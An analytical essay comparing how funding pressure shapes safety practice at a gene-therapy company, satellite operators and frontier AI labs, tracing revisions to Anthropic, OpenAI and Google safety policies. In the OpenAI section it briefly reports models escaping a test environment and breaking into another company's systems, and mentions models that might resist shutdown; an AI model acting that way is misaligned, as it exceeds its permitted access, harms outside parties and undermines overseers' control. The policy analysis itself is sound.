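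The decisions of two larger companies show how hard it is to infer a company's motive from whether it drops a drug. Pfizer dropped its own Duchenne gene therapy in 2024, after it failed a late-stage trial and a boy had died in another. Pfizer had many other products, so the decision fits Guedj and Scharfstein's account of established firms. But Novartis, also large and diversified, kept selling its gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy after two patients died of liver failure in 2022. The drugs differed in how well they worked and in how ill the patients were. These differences may explain the decisions better than the companies' finances do.

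Sarepta's financial weakness may even have helped the FDA get its way. The agency had little power to force Elevidys off the market quickly. It had taken two and a half years to remove a drug for preterm birth and 232 days in a more recent case, according to BioPharma Dive. But Sarepta was still negotiating the Elevidys label and planned to seek approval for another gene therapy later that year. A company that needs new products to repay its lenders can't easily risk a long fight with the agency that approves them.

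Lenders' influence is harder to see. Executives told the Leerink analyst that they would ask the company's lenders whether recent events counted as a "material adverse event", which might have triggered penalties under the loan. In August Sarepta exchanged $700 million of its 2027 debt for about $602 million of new debt due in 2030, plus cash and shares. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta extends $700M debt to 2030, adds private placement amid Elevidys uncertainty* reported that the interest rate rose from 1.25% to 4.875%. Yearly interest on that portion therefore rose from about $9 million to $29 million. The lenders charged more for the risk, but these terms included no commitments to patients.

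Shareholders lost far more, as the company's market value fell 92%, from $15 billion in June 2024 to about $1.2 billion in July 2025. The loss should make other companies careful about liver damage, but it is a poor measure of how much investors punished the silence, because it also reflects lower expected sales and the risk of losing the drug's approval. In July 2026 Sarepta hired a new chief executive to lead a turnaround (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*). Its cash and investments had grown by about $197 million in the three months to the end of June, to about $945 million (Sarepta, 2026).

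### What the FDA controlled and what it left to the companies

The FDA's strongest actions in both cases came after someone had died. It suspended the Pennsylvania institute's trials, put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold, and narrowed the approval for Elevidys. The Sarepta hold had less effect than it might seem, because the company had said two days earlier that it would pause most of those programmes to save money, and the trial in which the man died had already finished giving doses.

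The agency may do the most good before a trial starts, when it can reject a dangerous plan. Because it normally keeps trial applications confidential, outsiders cannot count the shortcuts it rejected or check whether companies close to running out of money proposed more of them.

Companies kept control over several important decisions in these cases. They could continue with a weak drug if the risk to volunteers was acceptable, and keep selling an approved drug after the FDA had asked them to stop. They also decided how quickly to tell the public about a death in an early trial. US law requires companies to publish the results of most later drug trials, but not of Phase 1 trials, and securities law required Sarepta to disclose the death only if it mattered enough to investors. Sarepta reported the man's illness and death to the FDA, and could have met its duty to the regulator without telling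 patients' families. The company was more forthcoming where the law required it, which supports the view that law decides outcomes.

The FDA's decisions were also open to influence. Patient groups campaigned for access to Duchenne drugs, and many such groups receive money from drug companies. The FDA widened access to Elevidys over its own staff's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sarepta's Duchenne Therapy Sparked Fears Even Before FDA's Order* (2025). Families facing a fatal disease may reasonably accept risks that a healthy volunteer would not, so this pressure cannot be attributed to investors alone.

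Gelsinger's death and the Sarepta dispute are famous because something went wrong, which limits what they can show about the effect of financial interests on safety. Suppose that 90% of gene-therapy trials involve a company or researcher with shares at stake. Even if those shares had no effect on safety, two disasters picked at random would both involve them 81% of the time. Finding a financial interest in both cases is therefore weak evidence that it caused either. Researchers would need to compare all the trials run by companies short of cash with similar trials at better-funded companies, including trials where nobody was hurt. They would also need to count pauses and dose reductions, because these can prevent the deaths that lead to investigations.

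## Satellite constellations: who pays for disposal when the funding stops

Unlike a drug company, which can stop its trials when it runs out of money, a satellite operator still has satellites in orbit, and someone has to pay for the staff and ground stations that steer them until they come down. Iridium and OneWeb both went bankrupt with satellites in orbit, while SpaceX's Starlink has had much stronger funding.

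### Most of the money comes before the first customer

Many communications satellites orbit 22,300 miles up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and seem to stand still. Three to five of them can cover the globe. A satellite in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 km, circles the planet in about 90 minutes and stays in a caller's view for around 15. It can pick up a weak signal from a handheld phone, but complete coverage takes at least 50 satellites, according to *The Rise and Fall of Iridium* (MacCormack and Herman, 2000). A group of satellites that works as one network is called a constellation.

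A satellite phone operator must build and launch nearly its whole network before it earns much. With only half the satellites, its phones would cut out half the time, and few people want such a service. Disposal costs money after a satellite has stopped bringing in revenue. An owner can often earn a little more by using the last of the fuel to keep a satellite in service instead of steering it down.

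### Why the harm falls on everyone

Satellite operators' two main safety duties are to avoid collisions and to remove satellites that have finished their missions. Objects in low orbit travel at about 17,000 miles an hour, so even tiny pieces of debris are dangerous. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026), millimetre-sized pieces are the most likely to pierce a spacecraft and end its mission. A collision between two satellites creates thousands of fragments, any of which can hit something else.

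A dead satellite threatens every operator whose spacecraft cross its path, but its owner bears only part of the expected loss. If a dead satellite is expected to cause $1 million in collision damage and removing it costs $400,000, an owner that would bear 5% of the damage saves only $50,000 by removing it, so it leaves the satellite in orbit. The same owner would remove it if its share were 75%, because it would save $750,000. Other operators have little chance of recovering their losses, because under a 1972 treaty the state that launched a satellite pays for damage in orbit only if it was at fault, and fault is hard to prove.

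Altitude also matters, because drag from the thin air eventually brings low satellites down. SpaceX estimated that one of its satellites, which failed at about 460 km in June 2026, would come down within ten months. Iridium's satellites fly at about 780 km, where a dead one can stay in orbit for a century.

### Iridium's bankruptcy and the plan to destroy a working fleet

Motorola, the US electronics company, announced Iridium in 1990 as a phone network that would work anywhere on Earth, and expected it to cost $3.5 billion. Large telephone companies refused to invest because they saw it as a competitor, so Iridium sold smaller stakes to partners around the world. According to MacCormack and Herman, it had to raise money repeatedly before it had any customers.

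| Date | Money raised or event |
|---|---|
| July 1993 | $800 million in shares, from 14 investors |
| September 1994 | Another $800 million in shares |
| 1996 | Another $315 million in shares |
| May 1997 | First satellites reach orbit |
| June 1997 | $240 million from an IPO |
| September 1998 | All 66 satellites are in place |
| November 1998 | Service begins |

Iridium borrowed the rest of the roughly $5 billion it needed, partly through notes paying 10.8% to 14.5% interest. It also cut its customer trial period from seven weeks to five in its hurry to start.

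By March 1999 Iridium had just over 10,000 subscribers, but a bank covenant required 27,000 by the next quarter. In August it defaulted on an $800 million loan, which put it in default on another $750 million, according to IJGlobal's *Crash and burn?*. It filed for bankruptcy on 13 August 1999, nine months after its service opened. It owed creditors more than $100 million a quarter, and its revenue in January 2000 was $1.54 million.

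Motorola still operated the satellites and held their US licence. In August 2000 it told the bankruptcy court that it would start taking the 66 satellites out of orbit because nobody had bought them. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that the work would take eight to nine months and cost up to $50 million, about 1% of the system's cost. Fourteen other satellites had already stopped working in orbit, and nobody could steer them down.

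The plan to destroy the whole fleet shows that bankruptcy need not leave satellites abandoned. Motorola was solvent and had a strong reason to act because it feared claims if a satellite fell on someone. Its insurance covered immediate disposal but would end if a new owner took over the satellites.

### The rescue and who carried the liability

Motorola never carried out the plan. In December 2000 a group led by Dan Colussy, a former airline president, bought Iridium for $25 million, according to the Clinton Library. That was about half the estimated cost of destroying the satellites. The US military wanted the network because it was the only one in low orbit that covered the whole planet. The Department of Defense (2000) agreed to pay $72 million for two years of service to 20,000 government users, with options that could raise the total to $252 million. Colussy later said in Smithsonian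 magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium* that Motorola had already uploaded the software to bring the fleet down.

The sale also depended on who would pay if a satellite hurt someone. Motorola would support it only if the US government protected it from claims, as Iridium Satellite's *Indemnification Contract* records. Iridium Satellite was the new owner, and it hired Boeing to run the network. The contract shared the liability in layers:

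- Iridium Satellite had to buy as much liability insurance as the market would sell, and keep it until every satellite had come down.
- Boeing had to pay the premiums if Iridium Satellite did not, and under a separate agreement it was responsible for harm caused by its own poor operation.
- Motorola had to keep its own insurance for up to ten years.
- The US government would cover most of Motorola's remaining losses.

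Taxpayers therefore took on the largest and least likely losses, but the government gained power over disposal. It could order Iridium Satellite and Boeing to remove the fleet at their own expense if the new company went bankrupt, changed hands or let its insurance lapse. Boeing's obligation mattered because a bankrupt Iridium Satellite might have had no money to comply. The government could also order the removal of any working satellite that had been in orbit for more than seven years, or postpone removal if Boeing certified that the satellite had enough fuel left.

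### The 2009 collision

On 10 February 2009 a working satellite, Iridium 33, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian communications satellite, 789 km above Siberia. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2009) called it the first accidental high-speed collision between two intact spacecraft. According to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009), a public forecast about two hours earlier had predicted that they would miss each other by 584 metres, and that week's forecasts included at least one closer approach involving an Iridium satellite.

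The crash produced more than 2,300 fragments large enough to track. Almost a third were still in orbit in October 2026, according to counts in Orbital Radar's *Cosmos 2251 Iridium 33*.

Iridium's rescue made the collision possible, because Iridium 33 would have been gone years earlier if Motorola had destroyed the fleet as planned. The satellite was launched in 1997, so by 2009 it was also well past the age at which the 2000 contract let the government order it out of orbit. The bankruptcy did not cause the collision, since the dead satellite belonged to a state rather than a company with shareholders, and Iridium 33 could have moved if its operators had received a clear enough warning. The customers who wanted the service, including the military, had good reasons to keep the satellites flying, but other operators bore part of the risk.

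### OneWeb's promises before and after bankruptcy

OneWeb planned to provide broadband from hundreds of small satellites at about 1,200 km, where a dead satellite can stay up for centuries. Critics worried about debris before the company launched anything. SpaceNews reported that OneWeb promised to equip each satellite with spare fuel for disposal and a fixture that a removal craft could grab. The company also promised to bring satellites down within five years of retirement, although the international guideline allowed 25. According to a later SpaceNews report, a OneWeb engineer said the company had set the disposal system's reliability above that of the revenue-earning equipment.

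OneWeb's disposal commitments were public pledges and design choices, and it had given nobody money to carry them out if it failed. It had launched 74 of a planned 648 satellites when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, after talks on new funding broke down. Linklaters' *OneWeb satellites and space junk* describes what the UK government hoped to gain by investing, including rural broadband, manufacturing jobs and perhaps a navigation system to replace access to the European Union's Galileo.

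The government and the Indian group Bharti put in $1 billion of new equity, and the company left bankruptcy in November 2020, according to OneWeb (2020). Experts had told a parliamentary committee that taxpayers might get little value from the deal (Computer Weekly, *OneWeb emerges from bankruptcy, prepares for 17 December launch*, 2020). The rescue kept the company able to control its satellites, although debris was not the main reason for it.

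OneWeb's promises remained in writing under its new owners. In an announcement by Bharti (2020), they said OneWeb would be "a model for responsible co-operation in Space". Eutelsat, the French operator that merged with OneWeb in 2023, says it designs satellites so that other spacecraft can remove them, and it scheduled a first demonstration for 2026. OneWeb launched most of its fleet after the rescue, so the main test of its five-year promise will come when those satellites retire.

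### Starlink's practice and its record with the regulator

SpaceX started Starlink with advantages that Iridium and OneWeb lacked. It already sold rocket launches, could launch its own satellites and found private investors willing to fund it for years. Starlink now provides more than two-thirds of SpaceX's revenue and made a $1.2 billion profit in one quarter, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

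The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses US satellites because they use radio frequencies. SpaceX volunteered to report to the agency twice a year on the health of its fleet, and the FCC made those reports a licence condition in 2021 and 2022. The latest report (SpaceX, 2026) covers the six months to the end of May.

SpaceX's satellites manoeuvred about 207,000 times to avoid collisions. They move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. The company also began bringing down more than 400 satellites, many of which had worked for less than five years. It says it removes satellites early when their type looks likely to fail, even though most never would, because a failed satellite cannot steer.

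SpaceX's report has weak spots. The company listed 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce a collision risk as intended, and blamed all of them on poor tracking data or an outage at a public tracking website. Three satellites were out of contact after SpaceX had begun to bring them down, but it counted only one as a disposal failure. It listed three more failures from June, after the reporting period. These numbers are very small for a fleet of about 9,600, but SpaceX reported them itself. It complains that few rivals have to publish similar figures, which also makes it impossible to compare its record with theirs.

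Early removal partly serves SpaceX's own interests. The company replaces old satellites with better ones, and it told the FCC that it removes satellites whenever doing so improves service. It also has the most to lose from orbital debris. Its fleet makes up about 75% of the world's active manoeuvrable satellites, according to the prospectus figures quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Quietly Admits to a Threat It Helped Create, and Can’t Stop* (2026).

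### What SpaceX told investors about debris

SpaceX described debris mainly as a threat to its own business. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed 11 days before its shares began trading in June, the company warned that crowded orbits could damage its satellites, limit its launches and, in extreme cases, lead to cascading collisions. It blamed less careful operators. It also warned that a cyberattack could disable many of its satellites and set off collisions that made whole orbits unusable.

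The company told investors that breaking debris rules could lead to fines or the loss of its licence. It also mentioned efforts to make operators strictly liable for debris, as US law does for toxic waste sites, so that they would have to pay for a clean-up even if they were not at fault. This supports the view that investors consider public harm when the law turns it into a cost for the company. But the prospectus promised investors no particular standard of disposal, and Elon Musk's ten-vote shares give him control of shareholder votes. New shareholders therefore have little power to require or block careful disposal.

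SpaceX does not usually insure its satellites, so it bears the whole cost of losing one. This gives the company a reason to avoid collisions, but also means that no insurer of those satellites can set conditions or inspect them.

The filing also showed how the task of disposal could grow, since SpaceX's plans could involve up to a million satellites, many of them for AI computing. If each lasted five years, 200,000 would retire every year. A 1% failure rate would leave 2,000 dead satellites a year, compared with about 19 for today's fleet. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, more than eight times Iridium's debt when it failed. Unlike Iridium, SpaceX has a profitable network and the money from its IPO.

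### From 25 years to five

For years the guideline in the United States and elsewhere was that a satellite should leave low orbit within 25 years of the end of its mission. In its *Second Report and Order* (2022), the FCC decided that this was "no longer sustainable" and cut the limit to five years. The rule took full effect in 2024. A company that retires 100 satellites a year and always uses the whole time allowed would have 2,500 dead satellites in orbit at once under the old limit and 500 under the new one.

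Compliance with the older guideline was poor. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Inmarsat, citing the European Space Agency, said operators were disposing of fewer than 60% of low-orbit satellites as required, according to Connectivity Business. The World Economic Forum's *Space Industry Debris Mitigation Recommendations* (2023) recommended that operators aim for 95% to 99%.

The FCC can fine an operator or refuse it new licences, but those penalties matter little to a company that is closing down. In 2023 the FCC issued its first debris fine, $150,000, to Dish Network for leaving a television satellite too close to a busy orbit after the satellite ran short of fuel. The rule also does not require operators to set aside money for disposal.

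### What a disposal bond would cost

In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on requiring satellite operators to post a performance bond for successful disposal (FCC, 2024). An operator would lose the bond if it left a satellite in orbit too long. The bond would give a careless operator a reason to save fuel for disposal, and if the operator went bankrupt, the regulator could use the money to pay someone else to steer the fleet down.

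Iridium could have funded disposal more easily before launch than in January 2000. Disposal would have cost $50 million for 66 satellites, or about $760,000 each. If Iridium had borrowed the $50 million before launch at 14.5%, the highest rate it paid, the interest would have been $7.25 million a year. That would have added less than 2% to the more than $400 million a year it already owed its creditors. By January 2000, $50 million equaled 32 months of revenue.

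A bond would be a greater burden for a start-up with a larger fleet. At $760,000 per satellite, a bond for 650 satellites would total $494 million, about half of what OneWeb's rescuers invested. The true cost of disposal should be lower, because small satellites can share software and staff. The operator could also pay a surety 2% a year, or about $10 million, instead of depositing cash. But the surety might demand collateral just as the company ran short of money, as coal miners' sureties can. Even a generous bond would not bring down a satellite that has stopped responding, because that takes another spacecraft.

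The bond that the FCC adopted in July 2026 discourages companies from reserving frequencies they never use, rather than paying for disposal. Operators that choose to have the FCC consider their applications alongside competing ones must post $10 million, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). The sum falls as they launch satellites and reaches zero once 90% are in orbit, which is 585 satellites for a 650-satellite network. The bond has therefore expired by the time the operator has the most satellites to remove.

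### Charging for time in orbit

Another proposal is an orbital-use fee, an annual charge for each object an operator has in orbit. Suppose the fee is $50,000 a year until the object comes down. A dead satellite that falls after ten months would cost its owner about $40,000, while one that stays up for a century would cost $5 million. The fee would therefore encourage operators to use low orbits and build reliable satellites, without prescribing how they do so.

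An annual fee of about $50,000 per satellite would cost Starlink about $480 million for 9,600 satellites, which is 40% of one recent quarter's profit. A start-up with 100 satellites and no customers would owe $5 million a year, which it would have to raise from investors. If a company went bankrupt, nobody would be left to pay the fee. Collecting part of it in advance, as a deposit, would solve that problem. If only one country charged a fee or required a bond, operators might license their satellites elsewhere.

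### Funding, regulation or self-interest?

| | Iridium | OneWeb | Starlink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | Bankrupt in 1999 | Bankrupt in 2020 | Profitable, with $75 billion from SpaceX's IPO |
| Orbit | About 780 km | About 1,200 km | Below 600 km |
| Promise on disposal | Motorola's plan to destroy the fleet | Removal within five years | Early removal, with reports to the FCC |
| Who paid when money ran out | Private buyers and the Pentagon | The UK government and Bharti | Has not arisen |

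Funding strength best explains why Starlink replaces working satellites early. The practice is expensive, and a company running out of cash would struggle to justify it. Besides being profitable, Starlink has an incentive to prevent collisions, because it expects to use the same orbits for decades and owns most of what a collision there might hit. Self-interest alone is a weaker explanation, because a company about to close has no future in orbit to protect, and OneWeb had only 74 satellites at risk when it failed.

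Regulation explains what outsiders can see better than it explains how these companies behaved. The FCC turned SpaceX's voluntary reporting into an enforceable duty, and without those reports outsiders could not count the disposal failures. But no rule provided money to dispose of Iridium's or OneWeb's satellites. Iridium would have removed its satellites from orbit because a solvent company held the licence and the liability. That fits an explanation based on law and control rights better than one based on a shortage of money.

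Three companies are too few to separate these causes with confidence. Starlink's low orbit would make its failures less harmful even if SpaceX were poor and careless, and SpaceX chose that orbit partly for faster service. Both bankrupt operators found buyers, largely because governments wanted the networks. No large constellation in a high orbit has yet gone bankrupt without a buyer, a rich former parent company or a government that needs the service.

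## How frontier AI companies changed their safety policies as they raised money

No US agency routinely licenses AI models the way the FCC licenses satellites. The main frontier AI companies publish dated versions of their own safety policies, so readers can compare the timing of each change in wording with the company's fundraising.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level its models had reached.

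The testing schedule made the promise fairly precise. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold so that a model at that threshold would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Training could then pass the threshold by almost a factor of four before the next test without the model becoming dangerous.

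Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". It added that a rival's having a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's original policy contained an explicit commitment to pause training, although *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it only implied a pause. Anthropic did write in its announcement that the system "implicitly" required one. No outsider could enforce the commitment, because Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the company's trust.

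Six days after Anthropic published the policy, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. Anthropic therefore made its strongest promise while raising money, and the promise did not deter Amazon.

### The revisions and the funding rounds

| Date | Funding | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4bn | First version, with the promise to pause |
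| October 2024 | Amazon agrees to invest another $4bn in November | Keeps the core promise but makes the tests less specific |
| March 2025 | $3.5bn, at a value of $61.5bn | Adds thresholds for dangerous abilities; drops a promise to define each level in advance |
| May 2025 | None | Narrows a security standard |
| September 2025 | $13bn, at a value of $183bn | None |
| February 2026 | $30bn, at a value of $380bn | Replaces the promise to pause with plans and conditional promises |
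| April 2026 | None | Gives the company's trust more power over outside reviews |
| May 2026 | $65bn, at a value of $965bn | Rewrites the threshold for biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Draft prospectus filed in June | Raises the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| November 2026 | IPO of about $81bn | None |

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time the company moved further from its original promise. But its valuation rose at every funding round, so any revision to the policy, looser or tighter, would have come at a higher valuation than the one before. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic tightened the policy by letting its trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

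The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened with a strong commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. However, it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. It also broadened an exception, allowing Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer, not only a rogue state, crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

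In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had completed one round of tests three days late and preferred thorough tests to rushed ones. It also admitted that its methods could not measure the sixfold margin with confidence. These are plausible lessons from a first year of practice. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the new terms were harder to check. Anthropic's reasons and SaferAI's criticism can both be right, since outsiders may find it easier to enforce a number than a judgement, even if nobody can measure the number well.

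The May 2025 change is harder to attribute to a year of learning. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model, from the threats that its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. It was not closing a funding round at the time, so the binding requirement it was about to face explains the timing better than pressure from investors does.

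### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. On its own, the company planned to maintain or improve its existing protections, publish safety goals and grade its progress towards them. It moved the stronger precautions to a list of recommendations for all developers, which it said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. This weakened its promise to pause, but the company strengthened its disclosure commitments by promising a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

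Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which no longer ruled out serious danger but did not establish it either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that the strongest level of protection against theft by governments was not yet possible.

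The policy rests mainly on an argument about competition. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also identifies the competition argument as the main justification. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI largely accepted it and found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. But GovAI warned that companies which had copied Anthropic's policy might now loosen their own.

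The stated reasons do not include money. This is only weak evidence that money played no part, because a company has little reason to publicize pressure from its investors. It is still some evidence, because OpenAI did openly report that investors had demanded a simpler structure.

An Anthropic insider defended the rewrite in a personal post. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Anthropic did have the power to revise the policy, but the 2023 wording reserved large exceptions for extreme emergencies, and ordinary competition from other American companies would hardly have qualified.

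### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes some promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
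| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A rival has adopted a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has no duty to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The company rewrote its policy to prepare for this case. Pausing alone would do the least good here, if Anthropic is right about who would set the pace, and it would also cost the company the most.

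The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, so the definition matters. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set one threshold at twice the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI. The July version also required twice the fastest sustained rate the company had ever seen without such help. Suppose models would now improve fourfold a year without that help, but had once sustained ninefold improvement a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' gains into one, so the April threshold would be 16-fold a year and the July threshold 81-fold. A 20-fold improvement in a year would meet only the April threshold.

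Anthropic explained that it had narrowed the definition to capture a dramatic acceleration, not steady progress that AI was merely sustaining. It soon announced, in its amended prospectus of 10 November, that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition, based on what it expected from future models.

### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger for this promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The next year, OpenAI created a capped-profit company, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

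OpenAI dropped its profit cap but kept the Charter's wording. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025. The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a rival and assist it if the rival shares its values and is close to building AGI. But OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions, so it could leave the promise in place and never act on it. The campaigners behind the 2025 letter against the restructuring have asked OpenAI to explain how it would put the promise into practice (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

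OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs the release of dangerous models, changed more. The December 2023 version let OpenAI release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release under the framework. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

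OpenAI published that revision of its safety framework about two weeks after announcing a funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. The investors' known conditions concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, and no public evidence connects them to the framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European Union law. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents.

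| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Internal safety advisers | They judge whether models cross thresholds and safeguards suffice | No equivalent role |
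| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the narrower document, so its lawyers had good reason to promise only what the law required. This explains the narrower text more simply than the critics' view that OpenAI is less committed to the broader document, which remains in force. Anthropic draws the same line, describing its Frontier Compliance Framework as its answer to the law and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies keep their legally enforceable promises separate from the ones their managers can rewrite.

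OpenAI's conduct gives the critics a better argument. It had committed to reviewing the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but 17 months after the April 2025 revision it had published no update. By then it had judged that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, for which the framework set no safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did slow down by pausing some training, but it was making up the rules as it went. It announced new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run ten days later.

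### Google DeepMind had no funding rounds

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has paid for it mostly from its own profits. If the need to raise money were the main reason companies weakened their safety promises, Google's should have held up better.

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes dangerous capabilities and how the company will respond to them. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the 2018 list of uses it would not pursue and revised the framework. In the new version, Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

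Google said it changed its AI principles because of competition. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, and James Manyika, another executive, described a global contest for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. That explanation is incomplete, since lifting the ban on using AI for weapons also allowed Google to seek more defence business. Anthropic made a similar argument about competition when it rewrote its safety policy a year later.

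Google has tightened some commitments too. In September 2025 it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale and to models that might resist human attempts to shut them down.

Google is a useful but imperfect comparison. Its parent, Alphabet, is a listed company whose managers care about its share price, and on the day of the February changes it told investors that it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects that year. By June 2026 Google was also planning to raise $80 billion in outside money for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Still, when Google dropped the weapons pledge, it could have paid for years of AI research without selling shares.

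Elon Musk's company xAI promised less to begin with. It gave up its public benefit status by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. In February 2025 it published a draft safety policy that covered only future models. It missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it finished in August. It joined SpaceX in February 2026. Because Musk controlled the company throughout, its record may reflect his priorities more than its investors', although the timing fits the view that raising money weakens safety commitments.

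### Money, competition, knowledge or government?

A shortage of cash does not explain the most important change, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, which came in the same month that the company raised $30 billion. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion in total and still held about $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus.

Investors' expectations might still have influenced the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, about three months later. A company preparing to sell shares to the public could find it awkward to explain a promise that might halt its next product. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues similarly that a promise to stop could not coexist with a valuation based on rapid growth. No public document shows that an investor asked for the change or that directors discussed it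 in those terms. Records of the negotiations would settle the matter, but only the parties have them.

Competition fits the dates better than fundraising does. Anthropic added its wider exception for careless rivals in October 2024. Google, which had no funding rounds, made its safeguards conditional in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own escape clause that April. The companies may have copied one another, but that would also be an effect of competition, because a company has less to lose from an escape clause once its rivals have one.

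Competition and the need for money are hard to separate at a company that depends on outside capital, because a company that falls behind raises less in its next round and on worse terms. Google's behaviour suggests that competition can weaken a safety commitment without the added pressure to raise money, but it cannot show how much that pressure contributed at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Better knowledge accounts for many of the smaller changes, such as Anthropic's longer testing interval, and for why Anthropic gave up on fixed lists of safeguards for models that did not yet exist. It does not explain why the company stopped promising to pause, because a company unsure whether its model is dangerous could just as well decide to wait.

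California, New York and the European Union moved to require companies to publish safety frameworks, which made it harder to have none. But the US administration's resistance to regulation ended Anthropic's hope that governments would bind its rivals, and the company cited this as a reason for rewriting its safety policy.

### Why compute contracts matter more than cash

Anthropic has enough cash to pay for a long pause, but its contracts would make one expensive. Its amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

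Anthropic has committed to pay far more for computing than its customers have committed to pay Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that much of the company's revenue comes from businesses that can cut their use or leave with little notice. In June it had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. It owed at least $475 billion for cloud computing, much of it whether or not it used the capacity.

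Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month and spends $6 billion, of which $4 billion pays for computers that train new models. It then pauses training. If it rents those computers by the month, its costs drop to $2 billion, and its revenue could fall by 60% before it lost any money. If it has signed a ten-year contract for them, it still spends $6 billion, so it loses $1 billion in the first month and more each month as customers leave for competitors' newer models.

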